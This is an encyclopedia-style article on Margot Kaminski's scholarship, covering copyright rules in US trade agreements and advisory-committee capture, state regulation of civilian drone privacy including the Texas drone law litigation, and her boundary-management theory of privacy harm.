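# Margot Kaminski at the Yale Information Society Project: trade agreements, drone privacy and the path to algorithmic accountability

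## The Yale years and the work on copyright in trade agreements

Margot Kaminski is an American legal scholar who writes on privacy, surveillance, intellectual property and the law of automated systems. From 2011 to 2014 Kaminski was executive director of the Information Society Project (ISP), a Yale Law School research centre on law, technology and information policy. Kaminski's writing in those years dealt with how the United States makes copyright rules through trade agreements and, in a 2013 essay, with who should regulate privacy when civilians fly drones. The trade work came first, beginning before the Yale appointment. Kaminski later became a leading interpreter of the European Union's rules on automated decisions about people, though it is not obvious how far the early work led to the later.

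### The Information Society Project and Kaminski's part in it

Jack Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, founded the Information Society Project (ISP) in 1997 and directs it. Internet Policy Review's short biography *Margot Kaminski* describes the ISP as a centre focused on what new information technologies mean for law and society. The ISP works through fellows, conferences and policy projects.

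There is little record of what the ISP's executive director did in Kaminski's time, but a later appointment suggests that the job combined management and scholarship. When Nikolas Guggenberger took the post, the Berkman Klein Center's *Nikolas Guggenberger named executive director Information Society Project* (2019) listed two duties, overseeing an ISP project on the digital public sphere and continuing research on platforms, privacy and antitrust. Kaminski's curriculum vitae is consistent with this, giving the titles of executive director, research scholar and lecturer in law for 2011 to 2014. Kaminski taught a seminar on access to knowledge with Nicholas Bramble and later with Christina Mulligan, and in spring 2014 taught a course with Balkin on artificial intelligence, robotics and the law.

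Before taking the post, Kaminski earned a Harvard degree in American history and literature, worked at a literary agency, interned at Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences, and spent a summer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for rights online. As a Yale law student in 2009–2010, Kaminski co-founded the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic, where students take on cases about press freedom and access to government records. Kaminski then clerked for a year for Judge Andrew Kleinfeld of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The clinic is relevant to the later scholarship because Kaminski's case against the trade negotiators rests largely on open-government law.

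On March 3, 2013, Yale Law School hosted a conference on location tracking and biometrics, a year after the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Jones* on police use of a GPS tracker. The Yale Journal of Law & Technology's *Location Tracking and Biometrics Conference* (2013) lists the ISP and New York University's Engelberg Center as joint sponsors. Biometric Update's *Location Tracking and Biometrics Conference to take place March 3* quotes Kaminski, as the ISP's executive director, on the questions *Jones* had left open about phone tracking, facial recognition and drones. According to EFF (2013), one panel covered biometrics, licence plate readers and drones together. These sources do not establish that Kaminski devised or organised the programme.

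Similar caution applies to the rest of the ISP's work. Yale Law School's *Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression Will Promote Freedom of Speech* (2011) announced in October 2011 a new free-speech institute that the ISP would administer. A gift from the lawyer Floyd Abrams made the institute possible, and the announcement names Balkin as the ISP's director. Kaminski's articles on trade appear to be individual scholarship rather than the output of an ISP project. Kaminski had published a student comment on the subject in 2009, two years before taking the job. The main collaboration was with people outside the ISP. *The U.S. Proposal for an Intellectual Property Chapter* (Flynn, Baker and colleagues, 2012), which lists Kaminski as third author, analyses the American negotiating text for a Pacific trade agreement.

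### Who writes the American proposals

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), an agency within the Executive Office of the President, drafts and negotiates the American proposals. Congress gave it a system of advisory committees in the Trade Act of 1974. During Kaminski's years at Yale, the committee for intellectual property was Industry Trade Advisory Committee 15 (ITAC-15). The USTR chose its members with the help of the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting "interested private organizations".

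Kaminski described the committee's membership in a passage that infojustice, a website on intellectual property and the public interest, reproduces at length. The committee included the Recording Industry Association of America and the trade association of the large drug companies, but no internet companies, academics or public-interest groups. *Capture, Sunlight, And The TPP Leak* (Kaminski, 2013) adds that makers of generic medicines and smaller innovators were also absent. The businesses and habits of these absent groups depend on the limits of copyright and patent law.

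Membership matters because the advisers see the draft text. The political scientist Susan Sell told Good Authority that the government had shared its Pacific drafts with about 700 "cleared advisers" but not with the public.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) is meant to stop outside advisers from taking over the agencies they advise. It requires open meetings, a balanced membership and committees that expire, normally after two years. Congress loosened each requirement for trade committees. They may sit for four years, and the USTR has kept them going longer. The USTR may close a meeting when disclosure would seriously compromise the government's bargaining position, and it routinely does so. Members of a sectoral committee need only represent interests in that sector, so a committee made up entirely of copyright and patent owners is lawful.

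Other open-government laws do not fill the gap. The Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish proposed rules and accept comments on them, does not apply to international lawmaking. The USTR answers requests under the Freedom of Information Act by claiming a national security exemption.

Industry advisers can comment on a trade agreement while its wording can still change, but Congress votes only once the text is final. Under "fast track", also called trade promotion authority, Congress agrees in advance to vote yes or no on the finished agreement without amending it. A senator who objects to one copyright clause must therefore accept it or vote against the whole agreement, including its tariff provisions.

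### ACTA and the question of authority

Kaminski first worked this out by studying the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and others negotiated outside the World Trade Organization. Despite its name, the agreement covered much more than counterfeit goods. In *The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement*, Kaminski (2010) highlighted the scope of criminal copyright infringement, the export of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA, the main American statute on online copyright) and a new international committee to deal with enforcement.

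*The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in the Public Eye*, published by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), records the USTR's repeated assurances that ACTA would require no change to any American statute. But ASIL's *Going It Alone* explains that an agreement that matches current law can still obstruct later changes to the law, because legislators may drop a reform for fear of breaching a treaty and courts may avoid readings that conflict with it. The article gives the example of a recent bill on "orphan works" (works whose copyright owners nobody can find) that may have been in tension with ACTA.

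Kaminski's own objection to ACTA was constitutional. It appears in Kaminski (2012), in *The U.S. Trade Representative's Democracy Problem*, and in a plainer version published on the technology site Techdirt in May 2012 (*Margot Kaminski's Techdirt Profile*, 2012). The Constitution gives Congress power over intellectual property, so a president who wants an international agreement on it needs either two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty or some authorisation from Congress. Fast track had supplied that authorisation until it expired in July 2007, and the governments announced ACTA that October.

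The administration first said that the president could conclude ACTA alone. In March 2012, after questions from Senator Ron Wyden, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued instead that Congress had authorised the negotiation in the PRO-IP Act of 2008. Kaminski, a former student of Koh's, replied that the provision he cited required federal agencies to coordinate a plan for enforcing intellectual property and was not addressed to the USTR. She added that a 2008 statute could hardly have authorised in advance an agreement announced in 2007. Her first argument is the better one, because the 2007 announcement only opened the process and the signing came in 2011. A law passed in between could in principle have approved what followed if it had been worded to do so.

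No court had to decide the question, because ACTA never came into force. The United States and seven other countries signed it in October 2011, and the EU followed in January 2012, amid street protests. In *The SOPA-TPP Nexus*, Band writes that part of the European opposition grew out of the American campaign that had just stopped the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill to block foreign websites accused of infringement. On July 4, 2012, the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39. The agreement needed six ratifications, and only Japan ratified it. Its defeat in Europe did not change the American procedure that had produced it.

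### From a democracy problem to capture

In the next major article, *The Capture of International Intellectual Property Law Through the U.S. Trade Regime*, Kaminski (2014) moves the debate from democratic accountability to regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industries it deals with instead of the public. The change matters in practice because a vote in Congress might cure a lack of democracy, but it comes too late to cure capture, since one side has already supplied the text.

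This kind of industry influence works through the information negotiators receive and does not require corruption. A negotiator has to condense American copyright law into a few pages of treaty language, and the people who read and correct the draft all come from industries that want stronger rights. They catch each phrase that is too weak for them, but no one is there to object when a phrase is too strong. Kaminski also points to negotiators moving between the USTR and the industries on its committee, but she treats the secrecy of the text as the central problem.

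The article's main finding is that intellectual property rules in recent American trade agreements differ "subtly but significantly" from American law. The USTR paraphrases the statutes, and Kaminski argues that its paraphrases depart from the law in three ways: negotiators turn domestic rules that industry dislikes into looser standards, write favourable court rulings into treaties as though they were settled law, and leave out the parts of a statute that limit the owner's rights.

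### A worked example: the second-hand textbook

In *Kirtsaeng* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a Thai student who had resold textbooks in the United States that were bought in Thailand, where the publisher sold them cheaply. Section 602(a)(1) of American copyright law makes it an infringement to import copies without the copyright owner's authority, but the "first sale" rule in section 109(a) lets the owner of a lawfully made copy sell it without asking the copyright holder. The Court held that first sale governs when a copy was made and first sold abroad with permission. It reasoned that the import ban is an application of the copyright owner's right to control distribution, and that first sale limits this right wherever the copy was printed.

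The treaty rule contains the import right but no first-sale limit. The leaked American text for the Pacific agreement, which infojustice published on the day of the ruling, required each country to let copyright owners prohibit the import of copies, including those "made outside that Party's territory with the authorization of the author". Article 4(11) of the US–Jordan Free Trade Agreement, already in force, had almost the same wording. Omitting the limit removes the freedom of a bookshop, a library or a student to import and resell a genuine book, which is a check on publishers who charge different prices in different countries.

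Quartz's *How US trade negotiators are secretly changing intellectual property law* took this example from Kaminski's paper. It added that advisers to the trade negotiators had filed Supreme Court briefs against the outcome in *Kirtsaeng* and had pressed the USTR to adopt their view in the treaties, which supports the capture account. Townhall published a free-market version of the complaint, which argued that *Kirtsaeng* put the United States technically in breach of the Jordan agreement because the negotiators had been "wrong about what U.S. law actually requires".

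That is a little unfair to the negotiators of the Jordan agreement. The question was open when they wrote the clause, and it was still open when the USTR tabled its Pacific text. *Evolving Copyright and the Relationship With the Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement (TPP)*, from Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group on access to knowledge and medicines, describes how American courts had by then split three ways. The negotiators wrote one side of an unsettled dispute into international law, the second of Kaminski's three forms of drift, rather than misreporting a rule. That defense no longer held after the March 2013 ruling. The draft that leaked that November was written months after the ruling but still contained the old position, and Kaminski could not reconcile the two.

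Kaminski's prediction about the consequences is weaker than her example. She feared that trade sanctions, or the threat of them, would push Congress to overturn *Kirtsaeng*. Tushnet (2013), in *The TPP and termination rights*, praised Kaminski's work on the conflict but observed that the United States has for years ignored its intellectual property commitments when domestic politics made that convenient, without allowing other countries to do the same. Events since then support Tushnet's view. Congress left *Kirtsaeng* in place, and the Jordan agreement is still in operation. A further trade deal that the two countries signed in July 2026 builds on its tariff terms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Signs Trade Agreement with Jordan*. If a clause like this binds either country, it is more likely to bind Jordan.

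### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Pacific agreement was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States was negotiating with eleven other countries, including Japan, Australia, Canada and Vietnam. In November 2013 WikiLeaks published the draft chapter on intellectual property. In a post on infojustice, Kaminski compared the chapter's copyright provisions with American law and found that others besides the first-sale clause differed from it.

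American appeals courts disagreed over whether a temporary copy in a computer's memory counts as a copy, but the US proposal required every country to treat it as one. The DMCA obliges websites to accommodate "standard technical measures" against infringement, but only those developed through an open, fair process involving several industries, and for that reason the United States has none. The proposal kept the obligation but dropped the words "multi-industry" and "fair", so measures could arise abroad that American law would not recognise. The DMCA also lets people sue anyone who abuses its takedown procedure and recover their legal fees. The proposal omitted legal fees for such abuse, though it included them in other provisions. It also left out fair use, the broad American exception under which Google had just won its case over scanning books.

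Not every change favoured copyright owners. American law makes non-commercial infringement a crime when the copies made within 180 days are worth more than $1,000. The proposal replaced that figure with the word "significant", which Kaminski conceded "could go either way". Lee (2013) gave a more moderate account of the same leak in *The Washington Post*, writing that the American positions largely mirrored American law but had an unmistakable bias towards rights holders. The two readings are compatible, because a paraphrase can follow a statute closely and still omit a clause that a library or a search engine relies on.

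The bias is easier to prove than the claim that capture explains it. The United States earns a great deal from selling films, software and medicines abroad, and a government might favour those exporters on purpose. Kaminski argues that the differences were not deliberate government choices. The best evidence for this is that some of the omissions match requests in the advisory committee's published reports on earlier agreements. Google also, by Kaminski's account, made more than half its profits overseas and stood to lose from the exported rules, so a government that simply wanted to help exporters would have had reason to consult it too. But omissions that nobody requested are equally consistent with haste, or with the difficulty of writing one clause for twelve legal systems.

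The USTR did shift its position somewhat. At a negotiating round in San Diego, it proposed a new provision on exceptions to copyright and praised the balance that American law strikes between rights and limits. Kaminski thought the wording was narrow and no substitute for fair use. Under the final TPP text, which the governments published in November 2015, countries were to "endeavor" to achieve balance. The text also let each country set its own first-sale rule instead of settling the dispute over imported books. Every other country except Canada, which was neutral, had wanted an international first-sale rule, so the USTR probably gave way to their negotiators rather than to better advice in Washington.

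The twelve governments signed the agreement in February 2016. Congress never voted on it, and President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The other eleven revived it under a new name in 2018 but suspended several of the provisions the United States had wanted most, including the longer copyright term and the rules on digital locks and internet providers' liability. Even so, Mertenskoetter and Stewart (2018) found that the revived agreement had strong procedures for protecting intellectual property and weak ones for protecting the environment.

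### The case for closed doors

Negotiators have serious reasons for secrecy, which Tung (2014) collects in *International Trade Law and Information Policy*. A negotiator who reveals their full position at the start gets a worse deal. Confidential talks let delegates speak frankly, trade concessions and back away from a position without humiliation. More participants can make agreement slower and costlier. John Jay argued in the Federalist Papers that treaties sometimes need "perfect secrecy". Congress reasoned similarly in 1974 that advisers were useless unless they knew the government's strategy and tactics, and that nobody could discuss tactics in a meeting that foreign governments might attend.

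The parallel defence of fast track is that other countries will not make their final concessions if Congress can reopen the bargain afterwards. Trosow reports in *Fast-Track Trade Authority and the Free Trade Agreements* that the USTR calls the procedure a "hallmark" of bipartisan trade policy and maintains that it strengthens Congress's position. Kaminski herself says that most legal scholars admired it.

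Kaminski concedes more than the polemical tone of the blog posts suggests. The Senate's two-thirds rule can halt treaty-making, and Kaminski calls abolishing fast track a "blunt instrument" that might kill international trade. Kaminski prefers narrower remedies: a reformed advisory system, precise and enforceable instructions from Congress, and more transparency. In the capture article, Kaminski asks Congress to apply FACA's requirements to the trade committees again.

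This answer is strong because it separates two exemptions that defenders of secrecy treat as one, the exemption from open meetings and the exemption from balanced membership. Jay's argument and the one from 1974 can justify closed meetings, but not one-sided ones. A librarian or a search engine's lawyer can keep a confidence as well as a record company's lawyer can, and once 700 advisers have clearance, a few more would hardly increase the risk of a leak. Balanced membership would not provide outside scrutiny, so Kaminski also wanted the text released. The USTR held "stakeholder phone calls" on subjects from dairy to textiles to intellectual property but showed no one the wording. Kaminski dismissed the calls as "transparency theater", a phrase from the 2012 article that Tung picks up. Later scholarship on fast track has moved toward Kaminski's position. *Trade and the Separation of Powers*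 argues that trade has little in common with the areas of foreign affairs where presidents have a real advantage, and that the local interests of members of Congress improve trade policy.

### The advisory system since 2014

Reform was piecemeal. Around the time of the capture article, the USTR invited applications for a new "Public Interest" advisory committee. Its charter kept the Trade Act's exceptions to FACA, so it too could have met in private, and a separate committee would have left the industry committees as unbalanced as before. There is little record of the committee. When Congress renewed fast track in 2015, it required the text of an agreement to be public for at least 60 days before the president signs it. The Maine Legislature's *Fast Track Timeline for TPP* places this publication after negotiations end, when outsiders can no longer correct a misleading paraphrase in the text.

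The complaint about content also continued after the TPP. When KEI (2019) advised the government on a trade agreement with Britain, it attached a comparison of American statutes with the agreement that replaced NAFTA, and argued that the latter's rules on damages for infringement were inconsistent with American law.

There is little evidence on the committees in 2026, and no sign that Congress has restored the FACA requirements, the reform Kaminski most wanted. Fast track lapsed again in July 2021. The Trump administration has since signed "reciprocal trade" agreements with Argentina, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, among others. Kaminski's 2012 question about ACTA applies to these agreements too, since she asked what a president may promise other countries before Congress has agreed.

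## Drone federalism: who should regulate civilian drones

In *Drone Federalism*, Kaminski (2013) proposed that Congress hold off and let the states go first in protecting the privacy of people whom other civilians film from the air. Her proposal covered only that problem. On trade, by contrast, she wanted Congress to take back control of rules that an executive agency was writing.

### An order to open the skies

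Before 2012, companies had almost no lawful way to use drones in the United States. Donohue (2018) explains in *A Tale of Two Sovereigns* that a 2007 policy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let hobbyists fly under voluntary safety advice and let public bodies apply for permission. Companies could test drones but not use them commercially. In February 2012, the FAA Modernization and Reform Act required the agency to work out how to bring all classes of drone into the national airspace by 2015, and to set up six test sites in the meantime.

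The Act's drone provisions do not mention privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public-interest group, petitioned the FAA in 2012 to address it. According to Kaminski's 2015 account in Slate, the agency replied that it ranks its rulemaking projects by their importance to aviation safety. But *Civilian Drones, Privacy, and the Federal-State Balance*, a 2014 Brookings essay by Wells Bennett, notes that the FAA cited privacy when explaining why it was behind schedule. The agency also took on some privacy work for the test sites, without promising to do so elsewhere.

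Ryan Calo concluded in *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst* (2011) that neither the Constitution nor the common law appeared to stop the police or the media from routinely flying surveillance drones over cities. He pointed to two Supreme Court cases from the 1980s. In one, police flew a plane over a suspect's backyard, and the Court held that this was not a search. In the other, an officer in a helicopter looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof, and the Court admitted the evidence.

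Calo still thought drones might be good for privacy in the long run. Most modern privacy violations, such as two advertisers merging their email lists, are hard to picture because nobody sees them happen. A drone overhead is visible, and people who see one feel watched whether or not anybody uses the footage. Calo compared this to the "instantaneous photographs" of society weddings that prompted Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write the 1890 article from which American privacy law grew. A backlash did follow, and by 2014, by Bennett's count, thirteen states had passed laws against surveillance by privately owned drones. But a statute about drones does not change the doctrines that Calo hoped to unsettle.

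### Preemption and the First Amendment

State laws that protect people from camera drones face two constitutional obstacles. One is preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress can write preemption into a statute. Where it has not, courts consider whether federal regulation fills the whole field, whether a person could obey both laws, and whether the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Mondaq's *Drone Preemption* gives two easy cases. A state ban on all civilian drones would be preempted, because the 2012 Act is meant to bring them into the airspace. A law against using drones for voyeurism would arguably survive, since it sets no altitudes or flight paths.

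On this reasoning, the safest privacy law regulates the camera rather than the flight. But the more a law concerns the camera, the closer it comes to restricting speech, which is the other obstacle. The First Amendment protects publishing a photograph, and some federal appeals courts extend that protection to taking one, because the state could otherwise undercut the right to publish by forbidding the recording.

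### The case for the states

In 2013 many people wanted Congress to pass a single set of rules for police and civilian drones. Kaminski starts by separating the two. Requiring officers to get a warrant is a familiar remedy for police surveillance, and it restricts nobody's speech. *Drones, federalism and the First Amendment* (Gritsforbreakfast, 2013), a Texas blogger's account of a podcast Kaminski recorded that August, reports that she distinguished five "axes" of drone use and found a clean solution for only one, police monitoring of the public.

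Kaminski also wanted state legislatures to regulate police drones rather than leave the matter to Congress. *Why State Legislatures Should Regulate Government Drones* (2014) quotes her support, with 40 other law professors, for a California bill that would have required warrants. She pointed out that after California's governor vetoed a similar bill on mobile phone searches, the Supreme Court took three years to reach the same rule. Other states acted sooner, and a Cato Institute (2021) publication cites Jake Laperruque of the Project on Government Oversight, who counted 18 states that required warrants for police drones.

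There is no such remedy with civilians, because the person flying the drone has free-speech rights too and may be a stalker, a farmer or a reporter. Kaminski adds that the states already deal with this sort of conflict. Bennett describes the existing law. A drone that hovers at head height over a neighbour's barbecue could be trespassing. A quick pass with a camera probably does not amount to "intrusion upon seclusion", the tort of prying into someone's private affairs, but a longer look might. Some states also have laws against peeping Toms, and a few have laws against paparazzi who use special equipment, while federal law has little that is comparable.

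Finally, Kaminski argued that because nobody knew in 2013 how to balance privacy against the right to gather information from the air, the states should try different answers. According to the California Law Review's summary of *Drone Federalism*, she thought that states should take the lead "at least for now" and that they would handle the tension with free speech better than the federal government. The claim about free speech is the weakest part of her case, since state legislators have no special skill in First Amendment law. Her argument holds without it, as long as a state's mistake affects fewer people than a national one and other states can learn from it.

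Gruber (2015), a litigator, objected in *Commercial Drones and Privacy* that varied state laws would burden a young industry before anyone knew what it would do. He said they would be like a patchwork of state internet privacy laws passed several years before the World Wide Web existed. He thought privacy fears about companies' drones were mostly imaginary, because most of these drones would work on farms, and quoted a remark that "corn doesn't mind if you watch it". He wanted Congress to set a federal baseline that would calm the public without holding back the industry.

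One problem with this position is that if state legislators could not foresee the uses of drones in 2015, Congress could not either, and a premature federal baseline would have been wrong in every state at once. The prediction about farms also looks poor now. Ryan (2026) reports in *States Sue FAA Over Drone Delivery Review* that Amazon plans to offer drone delivery in nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of the year. Gruber's point about cost is better, because a delivery company that flies in thirty states has to read thirty statutes, even if it does not intend to film anyone.

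Kaminski still left the FAA a role. By Bennett's account, the leading proposal for drone federalism assumes that the agency will use its licensing powers to help people find out about unwanted surveillance. People can't use a right to sue if they don't know whose drone was watching them. Bennett wanted the agency to go further and revoke the flying credentials of the worst offenders. Losing a federal licence would affect an operator in every state, which a state penalty may not. The drawback is that an aviation agency would have to decide what counts as a serious invasion of privacy, which it had declined to do when EPIC asked.

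### One photograph under three state laws

*Drone Federalism* ends with guidance to the states on how their rules might vary, and the early statutes show how widely those rules could differ. Kaminski's example in the 2013 podcast was a drone photograph of pig blood flowing from a Dallas meat-packing plant into the Trinity River. The federal Environmental Protection Agency later cracked down on the plant.

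Texas made it a crime in 2013 to use a drone to capture an image of a person or of private land "with the intent to conduct surveillance". Kaminski thought the law as written would probably make the photographer a criminal. A picture of the water alone might be legal if the river counts as public property, because Texas exempts images of public land. But a picture that shows the blood coming from the plant is an image of private land. Someone who noticed the blood by chance might be able to deny any intent to conduct surveillance, but a reporter who went back to document it would have a harder time doing so. The law has at least 21 exemptions, including one for professors and students working for an "academic purpose", but none for the press.

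Oregon treated drone photography as a kind of trespass, so liability depends on where the drone flies. A photographer could be liable for flying over the plant, but not for using a zoom lens from over the river. In *Slate*, Kaminski judged this approach "probably fine" under the First Amendment but weak on privacy, because a drone with a good lens can photograph a garden from outside it.

Wisconsin made it a misdemeanour to use a drone to photograph or watch an individual where they have a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The photographer would be safe under this law, because it does not cover pictures of the blood in the river, and workers in an open yard would struggle to claim such an expectation. Kaminski thought this law was the most likely of the three to survive a free-speech challenge while still protecting people.

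Her preference is sound in the slaughterhouse case, but Wisconsin's law may protect people in their gardens less than it appears to. Courts developed the phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" in cases about police searches, including the ones Calo cited. In those, the Supreme Court held that officers who looked into a backyard from a plane had not conducted a search. If Wisconsin's judges read the phrase the same way, the law will protect people indoors but do little for someone sunbathing behind a fence.

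### Federal action from 2015 to 2017

On February 15, 2015, the FAA proposed its first rules for small commercial drones and left privacy to state law and to a process that President Obama announced the same day. In a memorandum, Obama told federal agencies to collect information by drone only when it was relevant to an authorised purpose, and generally to keep it for no more than 180 days. He also asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to convene interested groups to write best practices for companies and private citizens.

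Kaminski welcomed the rules for agencies and thought the rest inadequate. Best practices are voluntary, and small drone operators have little reason to adopt them when the people they film are not their customers. The Federal Trade Commission can hold companies to their promises, but companies were then challenging its power to do more. Kaminski also feared that industry would dominate the talks. This concern resembled her complaint about the trade advisory committees, although the drone talks at least included the other side.

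In its final rule of June 2016, the FAA declined to include a preemption clause. It wrote that state and local government might be the best place to deal with some legal aspects of small drones, and gave privacy as its example. The resulting division of labour is close to the one Kaminski had proposed. There is no sign that her essay persuaded the agency, which was already describing its job as safety before she published it.

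Congress passed no general privacy law for drones. In 2017 it considered the Drone Federalism Act, which did not become law. The Heritage Foundation's *Cooperative Federalism and Low-Altitude Drone Operations*, which supported the idea, explains that the bill would have given state, local and tribal governments reasonable control over the time, manner and place of flights below 200 feet. Despite its name, the bill dealt with flights rather than the surveillance that Kaminski's proposal addressed. A federal pilot programme involving state and local governments ran from 2017 to 2020.

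Donohue goes further than Kaminski in arguing for the states. Donohue holds that states have sovereignty over the air up to about 500 feet and that Congress has little constitutional power there outside interstate commerce, but the FAA claims responsibility for the safety of the airspace "from the ground up". Kaminski's case does not depend on who wins that dispute, because her reasons for keeping Congress out were practical and possibly temporary.

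### The Texas law in court

In 2019, the National Press Photographers Association, the Texas Press Association and a journalist, Joseph Pappalardo, challenged the Texas law's surveillance provisions and its "no-fly" provisions, which prohibited flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and sites such as refineries. Their lawsuit is the best test so far of what happens when a state experiments with drone regulation.

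They had evidence that the law was keeping reporters from using drones. In 2018 a police officer told Guillermo Calzada, who had flown a drone near an apartment fire, that his pictures violated state law and that publishing them would be another violation. *The Dallas Morning News* stopped its photographers from using drones. The Texas Rangers baseball team refused to let a newspaper's freelancer photograph its new stadium from the air, then hired the same man to film it for publicity.

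In March 2022 Judge Robert Pitman struck down most of the law. He held that the First Amendment protects taking drone photographs as much as the photographs themselves, according to the Texas Association of Broadcasters' *Fifth Circuit Ct. of Appeals Overturns Lower Ct. Ruling* (2023). The law's exemptions also counted against Texas. The Dallas Observer (2022) quotes him as saying that a journalist would commit a misdemeanour by taking a picture that a professor could take legally.

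The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed the district judge in October 2023 and issued a revised opinion the following January. Writing for the court in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, Judge Willett (2024) quickly rejected the challenge to the no-fly provisions because flying a drone expresses nothing. Filming gets some protection, but Willett applied only "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law may limit speech incidentally if it serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In his view, the Texas law restricts how people take a picture, not what it shows, since the same image would be lawful from a helicopter, a tall ladder or "even a really big trampoline". He reasoned that the state had good reason to single out drones because they are small and quiet and reach angles that no ordinary snoop could.

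The photographers also lost their preemption claim, which challenged only the no-fly provisions. Willett relied on the FAA's 2016 statement about state law and on a 2023 fact sheet in which the agency again said it expected states to regulate alongside it. The law firm Wiley argues in *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments* that the court misread the fact sheet, and it expects further challenges. Even if Wiley is right, the 2016 statement names privacy as a subject for the states, so Kaminski's proposal looks fairly secure against preemption.

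Her prediction about free speech has held up less well. In 2015 she wrote that the Texas law "probably violates the First Amendment", partly because it did not depend on an expectation of privacy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the law, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on October 7, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Press Photographers Association v. Higgins* (2024). But the photographers had challenged the law as a whole, before anyone had prosecuted them. Willett left room for a defendant to argue that a particular prosecution goes too far, and the slaughterhouse photograph would make a strong case of that kind. He defended the law with the example of someone who films a neighbour "in the privacy of her own home", but the statute also covers the land of a factory that pours blood into a river, which has no comparable claim to privacy.

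Gruber doubted that a state like Texas makes a good laboratory, and the court record partly supports him. In about ten years, the two state agencies in the case never enforced the law. The one county prosecutor whom the photographers sued had brought at least one case, apparently against someone who secretly photographed a neighbour. That is too little enforcement to show other states whether the law protects privacy, though it clearly hindered newspapers. On the other hand, Pappalardo complained that he could not do the "complete reporting that journalists in other states are able to do". A national version of the Texas law would have restricted those journalists too.

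In June 2026, the Supreme Court also let stand a ruling that Michigan may ban the use of drones to find shot game (Dorsey, 2026, *High Court Leaves Intact Mich. Drone Hunting Restrictions*). The law does not concern privacy, but the ruling is another sign that free-speech challenges to state drone laws are harder to win than Kaminski expected.

### Drones in 2025 and 2026

The question has become more pressing because the FAA proposed rules in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which now often require individual waivers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and EPIC (2025) told the agency that these drones would carry more surveillance equipment over longer distances, and that people would feel watched unless the rules included privacy assurances. Their request shows the limits of what Kaminski's approach has achieved, because two of the leading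 privacy groups were still asking the federal agency for protection after more than a decade of state laws.

States are also challenging federal drone policy on other grounds. In September 2026 fifteen states and a Texas county sued the FAA over its environmental review of drone deliveries. In June the agency had proposed its own process for limiting flights near certain fixed sites (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*). Texas's no-fly provisions already cover much the same subject, so a final federal rule could reopen the preemption question that the Fifth Circuit settled.

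Federal power over the airspace has recently been the more serious threat to photographers. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, reports that in October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security obtained a flight restriction that grounded civilian drones over Chicago during an immigration operation, while federal agencies flew their own surveillance aircraft. *Drone Federalism* weighs a state's interest in privacy against a civilian's right to film, but it offers no remedy for this case because no state can open airspace that the FAA has closed.

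The ACLU's *Drones for Them Not Us* (2026) describes the wider setting of the episode, in which the government uses security powers to stop ordinary people and journalists from flying drones. It also warns that people on the ground won't be able to get useful information about the drones above them. If so, the FAA is failing at the one privacy task that drone federalism left to it. The agency's deadline for the long-distance rule is December 7, 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review four days before the deadline.

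## What privacy harm is: from drones to household robots

State drone laws varied so widely partly because legislators had no shared account of the harm they were trying to prevent. Kaminski's *Regulating Real-World Surveillance* (2015) tried to supply one for all laws that limit how private parties gather information in the physical world. Kaminski argues that without a theory of harm, states pass these laws piecemeal, struggle to justify them to voters and fit them badly to their purpose. Judges then have to weigh free speech, which they understand well, against an undefined privacy interest.

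Existing theories explained some privacy harms better than others. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", for example, the harm occurs when information moves from the setting where someone revealed it to one with different norms. This explains what is wrong with a doctor selling patient records, but it is less helpful for a drone hovering outside a bedroom window, where the intrusion seems complete before anyone shares the footage.

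### Boundary management and the state's two interests

Kaminski starts from the work of Irwin Altman, a social psychologist who in the 1970s described privacy as boundary management, people's continual adjustment of how much they disclose to others. For example, they close doors, lower their voices and tell a friend what they would not tell a colleague. On this view, unwanted isolation is as much a failure of adjustment as overexposure, so a hermit does not have perfect privacy.

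People make these adjustments by relying on their surroundings. They count on walls to block the view, friends to be discreet and listeners to forget. A recording device can defeat all three expectations, so Kaminski defines privacy harm as interference with a person's ability to manage disclosure and social boundaries as they go along.

This definition gives a state two reasons to regulate surveillance. The first is to give people notice so that they can adjust. Two friends on a park bench who learn that a microphone is running can change the subject or leave. The second is to keep some situations free of surveillance so that people do not have to adjust. A patient who sees a camera in a consulting room may leave out an embarrassing symptom, and notice does not solve that problem.

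Cohen (2013) brought boundary management into privacy law before Kaminski did. Cohen argued that privacy shelters a self that is still forming through culture and relationships, and that it does so by protecting "situated practices of boundary management". Kaminski turned the idea into an interest that a state can plead in court.

The two reasons can conflict. A sign that warns of a camera lets people adjust, but it also produces the self-censorship that a ban would prevent. To choose between notice and a ban, a legislature has to decide which changes in behaviour are bad, since a shopper who sees a camera and decides not to steal has also changed behaviour. Kaminski allows for this by referring to "undesirable" shifts, but a legislature cannot use Altman's psychology to identify them.

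### How the theory sorts real laws

California's paparazzi law fits the theory. It makes it unlawful to use technology to capture what a photographer could otherwise have got only by trespassing. Someone who sunbathes behind a high hedge has managed the boundary, and a photographer with a long lens can get past it without the sunbather knowing. This explains why the law can apply to a photographer who stays on the public road.

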